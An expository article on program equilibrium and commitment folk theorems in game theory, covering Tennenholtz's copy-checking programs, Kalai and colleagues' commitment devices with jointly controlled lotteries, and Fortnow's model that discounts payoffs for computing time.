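# How Moshe Tennenholtz's program equilibrium shaped economists' models of conditional commitment

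## Tennenholtz's game of programs that read each other

Program equilibrium is a game theory concept for situations in which each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action, and each program can read the others' code before it acts. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in his 2004 paper *Program Equilibrium*. He showed that two such programs can cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where standard theory predicts that both players betray each other, and he extended the result to games with any number of players.

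Economists took an interest because the programs give an exact meaning to conditional commitment, a binding promise whose content depends on what the other side has committed to. Such promises are common in commerce and law. Peters and Szentes (2009), in *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, mention a firm that pledges to lower its price when a competitor does, and an American state that exempts another state's residents from tax if the two have a reciprocal agreement. When both sides make promises of this kind, each promise refers to the other, and it is not obvious that together they determine what either side must do.

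### The base game

The prisoner's dilemma will serve as the main base game, meaning the ordinary one-shot game that the programs play for their owners. Two players each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. J. V. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, used these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
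|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever Column does, Row gets one unit more by defecting, and the same holds for Column. So both defect and get 1, although both would get 2 by cooperating. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Mixed strategies, in which each player chooses randomly and independently among actions, don't help. If Row cooperates with probability one third, Row loses a third of a unit on average compared with always defecting.

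A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to when the player replies as well as possible to their strategies. In the table it is 1, because the worst Column can do to Row is defect, and Row's best reply then earns 1. An outcome is individually rational if it gives every player at least the minmax payoff. A folk theorem shows that every feasible and individually rational payoff can arise in some equilibrium. The standard version applies to games that the same players repeat forever. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) recall in *Program equilibrium* that players in these games use trigger strategies, which punish anyone who departs from the agreed play by forcing that player down to the minmax payoff in later rounds. A one-shot game has no later rounds, so a punishment would have to respond to the opponent's strategy itself.

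### Why seeing the other's strategy is not yet a game

The obvious remedy is to let each player see the other's strategy before acting. The philosopher David Gauthier proposed something similar. His "constrained maximisers" cooperate with one another and defect against everyone else, while his "straightforward maximisers" always defect. Everyone's disposition is public. If these are the only two dispositions, two constrained maximisers are in equilibrium.

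Wärneryd (2009), in *Observable Strategies*, asks why the other dispositions are missing. There are four ways to respond to two dispositions, since a player could also cooperate with both, or only with the straightforward maximiser. But with four dispositions, a complete plan has to specify a response to each, which makes sixteen possible plans. A complete plan against those then has to cover sixteen cases.

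Wärneryd proves that a symmetric two-player game with at least two actions has no complete set of strategies that the players can observe. Let A be the set of actions, and suppose such a complete set S existed. A strategy fixes an action against each strategy the opponent might have, so S would have to be the set of all functions from S to A. Each s in S then plays some action s(s) against a copy of itself. Define a new function s′ from S to A by picking, for every s, an action different from s(s). Since S contains every function from S to A, it must contain s′. But s′ differs from each s in S in its action against s, so it cannot be in S, which is a contradiction.

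This is Cantor's diagonal argument, and it matters for game theory because an equilibrium is a best choice from a set of strategies. Without that set, "each player sees the other's strategy first" doesn't describe a game, and the claim that conditional cooperators are in equilibrium is meaningless.

Keeping the idea requires limiting either what players see or which functions are allowed. Wärneryd limits what players see. In his versions of the prisoner's dilemma, the strategies fall into two classes, and a player observes only the class of the opponent's strategy. A strategy then specifies one action for each class, so there are four strategies and no regress. Suppose class 1 holds "always cooperate" and "cooperate against class 1 only", and class 2 holds the other two strategies. Two players who both use "cooperate against class 1 only" are in equilibrium, even though neither can tell a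 conditional cooperator from an unconditional one. So conditional cooperation doesn't strictly require players to recognise copies of themselves, although most of the early work relied on such recognition.

### The forerunners

Nigel Howard (not J. V. Howard) avoided the circularity in 1971 by putting the players on different levels. In his metagames, a player may make an action depend on the opponent's strategy. Column chooses one of four rules for answering Row's action, and Row chooses an action against each rule. Suppose Column's rule is to copy Row, and Row cooperates only against that rule. If Column switches rules, Row defects and Column gets at most 1. If Row switches to defection, Column copies it and Row gets 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, but a lopsided one, since only Row responds to the opponent's whole rule.

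In the 1980s Ken Binmore suggested a more symmetric setup in which the players are Turing machines (the standard mathematical model of a computer) that exchange code numbers describing themselves before play. He still regarded cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as irrational, according to *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014). Preston McAfee, in an unpublished 1984 article, and J. V. Howard, in 1988, independently found a program that cooperates if the opponent's program is identical to it and otherwise defects. Later readers tend to associate this program with Tennenholtz.

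It isn't obvious that such a program can exist, because a program that stored its own full text would have to be longer than itself. Howard printed one in BASIC that avoids this problem by storing a second copy of its working instructions as data. It checks that the opponent's program consists of those instructions followed by the same instructions as data, a strategy Howard called MIRROR. In an imaginary tournament where five MIRROR programs and five programs that always defect each play every other program once, a MIRROR program earns 13 points and a defector earns 9.

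Luca Anderlini and David Canning asked the harder question of whether one of these machines could play rationally against every opponent. Canning (1992), in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, showed that rational play is possible within a natural subset of solvable games if the opponents are rational too. Barasz and colleagues count both men's work among the results showing that optimal play is impossible in general. Ariel Rubinstein's 1998 book on bounded rationality came closest to a general theorem. In its two-player game of machines, any outcome that each player can enforce by threatening a single fixed action is an equilibrium outcome. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) cites the book as a precursor.

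Van der Hoek and colleagues credit J. V. Howard with introducing the concept and Tennenholtz with formalising it. That seems about right, though Tennenholtz also covered every finite game with any number of players and allowed mixed strategies in both the agreed play and the threats.

### Tennenholtz's language and the copy-checking program

Tennenholtz starts from John von Neumann's point, in a 1945 report on computer design, that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare. In Tennenholtz's example, two programmers each decide whether to open private disk space to public use, with payoffs that form a prisoner's dilemma. Each submits a program, and a computer runs both.

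Each player's strategy is now a text, and a small formal grammar defines which texts are valid. A program can store a mixed strategy in a variable, test whether two items are equal, branch on the answer, and end with a command that assigns a probability to each action. Programs cannot loop, so they always halt. For a richer language, Tennenholtz would require every program to reach such a command whatever the other programs contain, while Lance Fortnow's later model allows programs with loops. An invalid text gives the player who submits it a lower payoff than any outcome of the base game, so no player has a reason to submit one.

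A program in this language can learn only which programs have the same text. The model escapes Wärneryd's argument because the language cannot express s′, the function that caused the contradiction. That function does the opposite of whatever the opponent does against its own copy, and no series of equality tests reveals what the opponent does there.

The copy-checking program compares the two submitted texts, cooperates with probability 1 if they are identical, and otherwise defects with probability 1. If both players submit it, both cooperate and each gets 2. If Row submits any other program, Column's program defects. Row then gets 0 by cooperating, 1 by defecting, or something in between by randomising, all of which are less than 2. The pair of copy-checking programs is therefore a program equilibrium, which is a choice of programs, one for each player, such that no player gains by submitting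 a different one.

Comparing texts also removes an ambiguity in the everyday promise. If two players each commit to "cooperate if and only if the other cooperates", both mutual cooperation and mutual defection fit the commitments. The programs' texts are fixed before either program runs, so comparing them has only one possible result.

Cooperation is only one possible equilibrium. Two programs that always defect also form one, and the theorem gives no reason to expect one pair over the other. The cooperative equilibrium is also brittle. J. V. Howard had already noticed that a few extra spaces in a line produce a different program, so two players who both intend to cooperate will defect if they format their programs differently. Comparing the programs' behavior instead of their text would avoid this, but in a general programming language no procedure can always decide whether two programs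 behave alike.

### More than two players

For the general theorem, write u_i for player i's payoff and s_−i for a list of mixed strategies, one for each of the other players. Player i's minmax payoff, which Tennenholtz calls the threat point, is

v_i = min over s_−i of [ max over i's own actions a_i of u_i(a_i, s_−i) ].

Pick any combination of mixed strategies that gives every player i at least v_i. Tennenholtz writes one program for everybody, which works like this:

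1. Store each player's part in the agreed combination. For every pair of players i and j, also store the strategy by which j helps to hold i down to v_i.
2. Go through the players in order. If some player i other than the program's owner has submitted a different text, play the owner's part in punishing i, and stop.
3. If all the texts match, play the owner's part in the agreed combination.

All players submit the same text but can act differently, because the text can refer to its owner's player number. If player i alone submits a different text, the other programs detect the difference and together hold i's payoff to at most v_i. The agreed combination already gave i at least v_i, so i gains nothing by deviating.

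The agreement can be unequal. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose Row always cooperates and Column cooperates three times in four. Row then averages 1.5 and Column averages 2.25. Both figures exceed 1, so some program equilibrium produces them.

With three players, it matters who deviated, as a game from Cooper and colleagues shows. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives every player 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can do nothing, transfer 3 from player 2 to player 3, or do the reverse. When all cooperate, each gets 6. Suppose player 2 submits a program that defects. If player 3 merely defects in return, player 2 still gets 8, which is more than the 6 from cooperation. Under Tennenholtz's program, player 1 also takes 3 from player 2, leaving player 2 with 5.

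### The half of the theorem without a proof

Tennenholtz concludes that the program equilibrium payoffs are exactly the feasible and individually rational ones. His proof shows that players can reach every such payoff, but not that these are the only payoffs they can reach. Peters and Szentes point out that the theorem doesn't rule out a program equilibrium that gives a player less than the minmax payoff.

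In a two-player game, every program equilibrium gives each player at least their minmax payoff on average. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that each player has a mixed strategy that earns at least this much on average whatever the opponent does. A player can submit a program that always plays this strategy and ignores the other program's text. The opponent's program can read the probabilities but not the result of the draw, so it can't push the player's average payoff below the minmax level. A player who was getting less would therefore switch to this program.

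With three or more players the argument fails, because a constant program may guarantee less than the minmax payoff. Suppose player 1 picks left or right while players 2 and 3 each pick heads or tails. Player 1 gets 0 if left meets two heads or right meets two tails, and 1 otherwise; players 2 and 3 get the same payoff whatever happens. If players 2 and 3 toss separate fair coins, player 1 gets 0 a quarter of the time with either action, and no other pair of independent lotteries can hold player 1 to a lower payoff. The minmax payoff is therefore 3/4. But the best constant program, which picks left and right with equal probability, guarantees only 1/2, since players 2 and 3 might both play heads. Players 2 and 3 could also hold player 1 to 1/2 with a correlated strategy, a joint lottery over combinations of actions. Some papers, including *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2013),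 build such lotteries into the definition of the punishment, but Tennenholtz's definition has the punishers randomise separately.

Whether players 2 and 3 can exploit the difference depends on the language. Suppose player 1's programs can only compare texts, while the other two players' programs can calculate the probability that player 1's program plays left. They both play heads if that probability is at least one half, and both play tails otherwise. Player 1 never gets more than 1/2, and the others cannot gain by changing, so this is a program equilibrium in which player 1 gets less than the minmax payoff.

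This can't happen in Tennenholtz's own grammar. There, players 2 and 3 respond in the same way to every text from player 1 that matches none of the others, so player 1 can write a new text that plays the best response and get at least 3/4. The same reasoning applies to any game with any number of players, so the coincidence he asserts is true in his language. Cooper and colleagues accordingly state the theorem as an "if and only if" and include the restriction on programs. Tennenholtz remarks that the exact syntax is not that important, but this is true only of the half of the theorem he proved.

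### Payoffs that need a shared lottery

Tennenholtz also restricts "feasible" payoffs to those that independent mixed strategies can produce. In the battle of the sexes, two players want to meet but disagree about where. One meeting point gives them 2 and 1, the other gives them 1 and 2, and failing to meet gives both nothing. If they chose the meeting point with a fair coin that both could see, each would get 1.5 on average. Separate lotteries can't achieve this, because the two averages add up to 3 only if the players always meet, and players who randomise separately will sometimes miss each other.

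Tennenholtz's programs compare texts and then randomize independently, so they can't reach a payoff of 1.5 each either. The players might reach it if they chose at random among several programs, because each program would then read a text that the other player had picked at random. Tennenholtz did not pursue this idea, but noted in a footnote that a "mixture of programs may be a subject for further study." Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet took it up, using commitment devices instead of programs.

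## Commitment devices: the model of Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet

The commitment model grew out of work on programs. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, note that their paper replaces an earlier one called "Meta-Games and Program Equilibrium", a title that referred to both Nigel Howard's metagames and Tennenholtz's programs. They had presented that version at conferences in Marseilles and Stony Brook in 2004, the year Tennenholtz's article came out. The 2010 title doesn't mention programs, which the paper treats as one example among several.

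A commitment device in this model is anything that fixes a player's action as a function of the device the other player has chosen. Examples include a computer program, an agent with irreversible instructions, a lawyer with a known temperament, an advertisement that promises to match competitors' prices, and a contract that binds each party only if the other signs. Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet ask what players can achieve with such devices in general, whatever form the devices take. Some of the resulting cooperation harms others. They cite two papers from 1986, one by Ehud Kalai and Mark Satterthwaite and one by Steven Salop, in which price-matching clauses make the monopoly price a dominant strategy for every seller, at the buyers' expense.

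### Why a device must respond to a device

Suppose two retailers each advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. If "price" means what the competitor finally charges, each retailer must charge $50 less than the other, which is impossible. Similarly, in the prisoner's dilemma, if one player promises to match the other's action and the second promises to do the opposite of the first, no pair of actions keeps both promises.

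Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each device respond to the other device rather than to the action it produces. In their version, an advertisement consists of a posted price p and a rule h that the retailer applies to the competitor's posted price. The two selling prices are h₁(p₂) and h₂(p₁). In the example, both retailers post $500, and their rules set both selling prices at $450. Someone, perhaps the newspaper, has to reject advertisements that don't determine a price against every permitted rival advertisement.

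The alternative is to let players condition on actions and add a rule for contradictory promises. Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, give everyone the worst payoff in the game when the promises fit no outcome, or fit several outcomes, none of which is best for everyone. This works reasonably well for two players. With four or more, every combination of actions, however bad, becomes an equilibrium, because the players can choose promises that no single player can bring back into agreement, and the rule for contradictions then provides all the punishment.

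### Device spaces and voluntary devices

A device space consists of a set of devices for each player, D₁ and D₂, and a joint response function R that assigns a pair of base-game actions to every pair of devices. The players choose devices d₁ and d₂ simultaneously and receive the payoffs of the actions R(d₁, d₂). Any complete table of responses defines an ordinary game of this kind. Wärneryd's contradiction doesn't arise, because it requires a set containing every possible response function, and a device space can leave most of them out.

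Nigel Howard had needed an infinite hierarchy of rules about rules to avoid the circularity. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, a 2007 version of the paper, compares its shortcut with John Harsanyi's treatment of incomplete information, which replaced an infinite hierarchy of beliefs about beliefs with a simple set of player types.

The authors also want players to be free not to commit. A device space is voluntary if, for each of a player's actions, it contains a "neutral" device with two properties:

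- It plays that action whatever device the opponent has chosen.
- No device of the opponent responds differently to one neutral device than to another.

The opponent's device can detect that a player has opted out of committing, but not which action the player has picked. Commitment is voluntary only in a weak sense, since the opponent's device may still punish the player for opting out.

### The divorce lawyers

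A divorcing couple plays a prisoner's dilemma in which each side can be cooperative (c) or aggressive (a). Each can hire a lawyer, and lawyers know one another's types. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive toward everyone else. Either spouse can also do without a lawyer, which adds two neutral devices. The response function is this table, with the row player's action first:

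| | Flexible | Tough | Alone, c | Alone, a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flexible** | c, c | a, a | a, c | a, a |
| **Tough** | a, a | a, a | a, c | a, a |
| **Alone, c** | c, a | c, a | c, c | c, a |
| **Alone, a** | a, a | a, a | a, c | a, a |

The column player's actions in the bottom two rows are identical, so the row player's choice without a lawyer stays private, as the definition requires.

With J. V. Howard's payoffs, a flexible lawyer earns the row player 2, 1, 3 and 1 across the four columns. A tough lawyer earns 1, 1, 3 and 1, the same as being aggressive without a lawyer. Cooperating without a lawyer earns 0, 0, 2 and 0. The flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives and is better against another flexible lawyer. It is therefore an equilibrium for both players to choose flexible lawyers, and the couple cooperates.

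Two aggressive spouses without lawyers are also in equilibrium, but here the players have a reason to prefer the cooperative pair, which Tennenholtz's theorem did not provide. That reason depends on the menu of lawyers being short. If the menu included a third kind of lawyer who cooperates only with tough lawyers, a tough lawyer would earn 3 against that kind and a flexible one would earn 1, so the flexible lawyer would no longer be the safe choice.

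### A game where pure actions are not enough

The couple's agreement needs no randomness. Kalai and colleagues construct a harder case, which they call a game with fighting options. A trend setter and a copier each choose one of two styles or relinquish the market:

| | Copier: style A | Copier: style B | Copier: relinquish |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trend setter: style A** | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 10, 0 |
| **Trend setter: style B** | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 10, 0 |
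| **Trend setter: relinquish** | 0, 10 | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

If neither relinquishes, the copier wants the styles to match and the trend setter wants them to differ. Each player's minmax payoff is 2, which the opponent enforces by flipping a fair coin to choose a style. No single cell of the table gives both players at least 2.

Tennenholtz's theorem covers payoffs from independent mixed strategies. Suppose each player relinquishes with probability p and otherwise picks a style with a fair coin. A player gets 2 on average if neither relinquishes, 10 if only the opponent does, and nothing otherwise. The average is

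2(1 − p)² + 10p(1 − p) = 2 + 6p − 8p²,

which is highest at p = 3/8, where each player gets 3 1/8. The authors give this as the largest equal payoff that Tennenholtz's result can deliver. That is very slightly too low. If the trend setter always fights with style A and relinquishes 41% of the time, while the copier fights with style B and relinquishes 33% of the time, they get about 3.13 and 3.14. But independent mixing can't bring both players anywhere near 5, because they sometimes fight and sometimes both relinquish. A shared coin that decides who relinquishes would give each of them exactly 5 on average.

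In a repeated game the two players could take turns. A single round needs a substitute for the shared coin. It also needs a random punishment, because a player who punishes with a predictable style gives the opponent a payoff of 3 instead of 2. The model's devices are deterministic, so the players have to supply both kinds of randomness when they choose their devices.

### The theorem and its proof

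The commitment folk theorem holds that every finite two-player game has a voluntary device space whose equilibria together achieve the payoffs of all individually rational correlated strategies.

In the space that proves the theorem, each device is a triple (x, r, s):

- x is a code for a joint lottery, which lists a probability for each combination of the two players' actions. A player can submit the symbol ⊥ instead to opt out.
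- r is a number between 0 and 1.
- s is a fall-back action.

The response function compares the codes:

R((x₁, r₁, s₁), (x₂, r₂, s₂)) = f(x₁, r₁ + r₂ − ⌊r₁ + r₂⌋) if x₁ = x₂ and x₁ ≠ ⊥, and (s₁, s₂) otherwise.

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ round down to a whole number, so r₁ + r₂ − ⌊r₁ + r₂⌋ is the fractional part of the sum. The function f uses that fraction to pick a combination of actions. The interval from 0 to 1 is divided into consecutive stretches, one for each combination and as long as its probability, and f picks the combination whose stretch contains the fraction. In symbols, f picks the first combination j for which x₁ + … + xⱼ ≥ r, where the x's are now the probabilities in the code and r is the fraction.

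Given any individually rational correlated strategy, both players submit its code. Each draws r uniformly at random and separately draws s from the mixed strategy that holds the opponent to the minmax payoff. A player could deviate in three ways.

1. *Choose r differently.* Whatever number one player picks, adding the other's random number and dropping the whole part leaves every fraction equally likely, much as a fair roulette wheel stays fair wherever the croupier starts it. So the odds don't change. This is a jointly controlled lottery, a random draw from both players' secret numbers that neither can bias alone.
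2. *Choose s differently.* The codes still match, so the fall-back actions are irrelevant.
3. *Submit a different code, or ⊥.* The codes no longer match, and the opponent's fall-back action comes from the minmax strategy. The deviator gets at most the minmax payoff on average, and the agreement already gave at least that.

Neither player can gain by deviating, so the two randomized choices of device form an equilibrium. The space is voluntary because (⊥, 0, s) plays s whatever device the opponent chooses, and the opponent's response to it is the same for every s.

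In the game with fighting options, the code could put probability 1/2 on "trend setter plays A, copier relinquishes" and 1/2 on the reverse. Suppose the trend setter draws 0.7 and the copier draws 0.6. The sum is 1.3, and its fractional part, 0.3, is below 1/2. This selects the first outcome, so the copier relinquishes and gets nothing. The copier would now prefer to back out and fight, but the device has already fixed the action. Before the draw, each player's expected payoff was 5. In the battle of the sexes, the same lottery gives each player an expected payoff of 1.5, which independently randomizing programs could not reach.

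In a voluntary two-player device space, no equilibrium can give either player less than the minmax payoff. This is the converse that Tennenholtz left unproved. The earlier argument about two-player program games carries over because the voluntary condition lets a player choose at random among the neutral devices, and the opponent's device can't react to the action drawn. Punishments can go lower when the opponent's program can simulate a player's program and see the action drawn, as in Fortnow's model.

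### What the device space leaves out

The proof depends on excluding certain devices. A device that read the trend setter's fall-back style could copy it and earn 3. Agreements that gave the copier only 2.5 would then fail, though the agreement on 5 each would survive. A device that adjusted its own number after reading the opponent's could rig the lottery. Kalai and colleagues say they leave such devices out to keep the proof simple. They suggest that a richer space could instead contain devices that punish any opponent's device for conditioning on a player's choice of punishment.

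They also describe how people might keep the numbers secret in practice. Two parents each want custody of a child. If one insists and the other yields, the one who insists gets 3 and the other gets 2; otherwise both get nothing. Each signs a contract and attaches a sealed envelope containing the number 1 or 2. If the numbers match, the first parent gets custody, and if they differ, the second does. A parent who picks the number with a fair coin has an expected payoff of 2.5, whatever the other parent writes.

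Cryptography can replace the envelope. Each side openly writes down a very large number that is the product of either two or three primes. Nobody else can feasibly work out how many prime factors the number has, but the side that made it can reveal the factors after both have signed.

### Where the extra payoffs come from

Tennenholtz's programs are in one respect more flexible than these devices, since a program can output a mixed strategy and a device outputs a single action. The devices still reach more payoffs because Kalai and colleagues let players randomize over devices, while Tennenholtz analyzed only deterministic choices of program and left mixtures for later study. The advantage comes from this randomization, not from replacing programs with something more abstract. Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, remarks that the same proof technique gives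 a similar result for Tennenholtz's model once players may randomize over programs. But the programs would have to extract the number stored in the other text, not just test whether the two texts are identical.

Two older ideas in economics fall short of the theorem. In Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium, an outside mediator draws an outcome at random and privately tells each player what to do. A mediator could flip the coin in the game with fighting options, but a player told to relinquish would ignore the advice, because either fighting style would give that player more. Under correlated equilibrium, each player gets only 2 in this game. A 1991 theorem on delegation by Chaim Fershtman, Kenneth Judd and Ehud Kalai does bind the players, through agents, but it covers only pure outcomes that improve on a pure Nash equilibrium. The game with fighting options has no pure equilibrium, so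 the 1991 theorem does not apply to it.

### Finite menus and more players

The proof uses an infinite device space, but a finite one is enough for most purposes. For any whole number n, Kalai and colleagues construct a finite voluntary space that reaches every individually rational correlated strategy whose probabilities are multiples of 1/n. For the fair coin, n = 2 is enough. The players choose their numbers from 1/n, 2/n, …, 1, and a computer can work out the response in time polynomial in log n, which is roughly the number of digits in n.

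For games with rational payoffs, a finite voluntary space can reach every feasible and individually rational payoff exactly only if the set of those payoffs is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. Suppose the set has a sloping edge. An average payoff on that edge can come only from outcomes on the edge. Along it, the players' interests are either exactly opposed or exactly aligned, and in a finite game of either kind, all the equilibria that use every device give the same payoff. A finite space contains finitely many such smaller games, so it can reach only finitely many of the infinitely many points on the edge. The prisoner's dilemma fails this condition because its set, with corners at (1, 1), (1, 2.5), (2, 2) and (2.5, 1), has two sloping edges.

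Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet only sketch the extension to more than two players. If someone deviates, the others use their secret numbers to choose a joint punishment. Because this punishment is correlated, it can be harsher than Tennenholtz's, as in the earlier example with heads and tails.

Peters and Troncoso Valverde (2012), in *A Folk Theorem for Competing Mechanisms*, prove that, with any number of players, no single player can bias the fractional part of the sum if the others draw their numbers at random. They then use the lottery in a model where commitments don't refer to one another. Each player promises to act as the others recommend, and if someone refuses to make this promise, the others recommend a punishment. The construction needs at least seven players because each player publishes an encrypted message with two keys, then privately sends one key to three other players and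 the second key to a different three.

### The authors' reservations

Kalai and colleagues call their devices mathematical constructs that may not be "natural" in real life, and leave it to psychology and other fields to identify which ones are. They also leave open whether an outside body supplies the menu of devices or the players develop it themselves. An outside body would not need to know the players' payoffs because, as Kalai and colleagues had pointed out in 2007, the construction uses only the players' possible actions.

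Coordination is a more serious difficulty. The theorem produces a huge number of equilibria, and the players reach a cooperative one only if their codes are identical. Suppose the trend setter and the copier both want 5 each, but one writes a lottery in which the trend setter wins with style A and the other writes the same lottery with style B. The lotteries are worth the same to both players, but the codes differ, so the players fight and get 2 each. In the 2007 version, Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet concede that the construction needs "substantial coordination" to do better than minmax play. They suggest a default lottery, such as the one with the largest total payoff, that players could commit to without spelling out the probabilities.

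The 2010 paper relies on conversation instead. A real-estate agent may have any number of contracts in the office, and a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. Without talking, they would probably choose different ones, but a nonbinding discussion beforehand usually solves the problem. This is plausible for a house sale. Because the model relies on that discussion, it explains why the parties keep an agreement but not how they reach one.

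In *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) raise the related objection that devices which recognize particular other devices can't cooperate with unfamiliar ones that would have made the same decisions. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) adds that players may find it impractical to reveal their commitments to each other.

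## Programs that pay for computing time: Fortnow's model

The commitment model needs someone to supply a menu of devices that always produce a response. Lance Fortnow's model, presented at a Stanford conference in 2009, instead lets players submit any computer program. Tennenholtz's ban on loops ensures that programs halt, but it excludes most of the programs people write, including any that could run an arbitrary opponent's program to see what it does. If loops are allowed, however, two programs can simulate each other forever. Peters and Szentes avoid this problem by replacing programs with formulas that nobody has to run. Fortnow keeps the programs but lowers players' payoffs according to the computing time their programs use.

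### The price of a step

Economists usually assume that people value a dollar next year less than a dollar today, so their models shrink a payoff by a fixed factor for each period of delay. The blog post *Discounted Time* (2008) applied this idea to computation. Computer scientists tend to set hard time limits, but someone who is happy with an answer after an hour would not mind much if it took 61 minutes.

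Fortnow fixes a number δ slightly below 1 and multiplies a player's payoff by δ^t if that player's program runs for t steps. He suggests 1 − 10⁻¹² as a realistic value of δ. At that value, running for a million steps reduces the payoff by about a millionth, and running for a trillion steps reduces it by about 63%.

The remaining rules cover programs that never output a valid action:

- If neither program does, both players get zero.
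- If only one program does, its owner gets the highest payoff that this action could earn against any reply, reduced for time. The other player gets zero.

The second rule means that a player can't hurt the opponent by submitting a program that hangs. For the same reason, a player's payoff is reduced only by the running time of their own program. Fortnow and Santhanam (2009), in *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time*, add that a player who finishes early can do something else while the opponent is still computing. They also explain that payoffs in such models should not be negative, because delay would shrink a loss and a player who expected to lose would stall.

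### The theorem and its proof

Fortnow's folk theorem, like the commitment folk theorem, covers correlated strategies in two-player games. It applies to any correlated strategy that gives each player at least a certain punishment payoff, provided that each player's best payoff in the game is above that level. For any margin of error, there is then a δ below 1 for which some equilibrium gives both players expected payoffs within that margin of their payoffs from the correlated strategy. Players may choose at random among programs, but each program is deterministic.

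The construction has four steps.

1. Round the target probabilities to multiples of 1/2ⁿ, with n large enough that the payoffs hardly change. Each combination of actions can then have its share of the 2ⁿ possible strings of n bits.
2. Each player draws one such string uniformly at random and writes it into the program.
3. The program checks whether the opponent's text has the expected form, apart from the string. If it does, the program combines the two strings by exclusive-or, which gives 0 where the bits agree and 1 where they differ. The resulting string selects a combination of actions, and the program plays its owner's part.
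4. If the opponent's text has any other form, the program simulates the opponent's program on the two submitted texts. If the simulation produces an action, the program plays the reply that leaves the opponent with the least.

One bit is enough for the equal split in the game with fighting options. A result of 0 means that the trend setter plays style A and the copier relinquishes, and a result of 1 means the reverse. If both players write 1, the result is 0 because the bits agree, and the copier gets nothing.

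A player who favors some strings over others gains nothing, because the exclusive-or of any string with a uniformly random one is uniformly random. This is another jointly controlled lottery. Unlike Kalai and colleagues, Fortnow can admit programs that read the opponent's number and then adjust their own, because the texts of such programs don't have the expected form and the opponent's program punishes them. A program that skips the check to save time is punished for the same reason. The running time must not depend on the string, or players would prefer strings that take less time.

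A player who submits a different program therefore faces the punishment in step 4. If the program never halts, the player gets zero.

The payoffs are approximate because there are uncountably many lotteries but only countably many programs, and because the time spent running the programs always reduces the payoffs slightly. If each program in the example takes a million steps, each player expects 4.999995 instead of 5. The equilibrium itself is exact, since no deviation brings even a tiny gain. But Fortnow picks the programs first and then a δ close enough to 1 that their running time barely reduces the payoffs, so the theorem doesn't guarantee much when computing time reduces payoffs substantially.

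### How low the punishment can go

Fortnow calls the punishment payoff the "pure minimax" in some places and the "pure maximin" in others, and his formula for each player contains the other player's payoffs. The proof settles what it must be. The punishing program finds out the deviator's action before it replies, so a deviating player i facing opponent j gets at most

max over i's actions a_i of [ min over j's actions a_j of u_i(a_i, a_j) ].

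This is the pure maximin payoff, the most a player can guarantee with a single non-random action that the opponent sees before replying.

Fortnow doesn't work out the game with fighting options, but his proof implies that the trend setter's punishment payoff in it is 1. If the trend setter submits a program that plays style A, the copier's program simulates it, matches the style and leaves the trend setter with 1. Style B does no better, and relinquishing can leave the trend setter with nothing. With voluntary devices the punishment payoff was 2, because the copier's device could not detect which style the trend setter had randomly chosen. In Fortnow's model, a player can still toss a coin to choose between two programs, but the opponent's program then reads and runs the chosen program. If programs could toss their own coins while running, a simulation would not reveal the final action, and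 the trend setter could again guarantee a payoff of 2.

The lower figure allows more agreements, including lopsided ones. Suppose the trend setter wins the market 15% of the time and the copier wins it 85% of the time, for average payoffs of 1.5 and 8.5. With voluntary devices, the trend setter would refuse this agreement because it can get 2 by fighting. In Fortnow's model, refusing brings only 1, so the agreement is stable if computing time reduces payoffs little enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, the punishment payoff is 1 in both models.

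### A game with no room for a threat

The condition that each player's best payoff exceeds the punishment payoff, which Fortnow calls a non-empty interior, is necessary. He shows this with the following game:

| | Column: L | Column: R |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: U** | 1, 5 | 1, 4 |
| **Row: D** | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

Row can always get 1 by playing U and can never get more. Suppose the players aim for average payoffs of 1 and 3, perhaps by playing (U, L) half the time and (D, R) the other half. Row has no reason to run a program that checks program texts, because one that plays U immediately earns the same 1 and takes less time. So Row will only submit programs that act immediately, and some of them must play U for Column to average 3.

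Column's best response is to play L at once, because L is better than R against U and just as good against D. Column could submit a program that reads Row's text and plays R only against D, but this earns no more and takes longer. Once Column always plays L, D gives Row nothing, so Row always plays U and the payoffs are close to 1 and 5. No equilibrium comes near 1 and 3, however slightly computing time reduces payoffs, because even a tiny reduction decides the choice of a player who is otherwise indifferent.

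### Naming the largest integer, and chess

Charging for time also helps in some games with infinitely many actions. In the largest-integer game, each of two players names an integer. Whoever names the larger one wins 100, and a tie gives each player 50. The game has no Nash equilibrium, even when players can choose at random, because either player can always name a number large enough to beat the other's choice almost every time.

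Fortnow's program for this game names 1 if the opponent's text has the expected form. Otherwise it simulates the opponent's program and names an integer one higher. If both players submit this program, they tie at 1, and each gets 50 minus a small deduction for computing time. A player who submits a different program gets nothing, because that program either names the smaller number or runs forever.

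Fortnow and Santhanam analyze the same game for players whose payoffs shrink as they spend time computing, but who can't read each other's programs. The game still has an equilibrium, but both players spend so long producing enormous numbers that their payoffs fall to zero. So a time penalty is enough to create an equilibrium, but the players must be able to read each other's programs to keep the prize.

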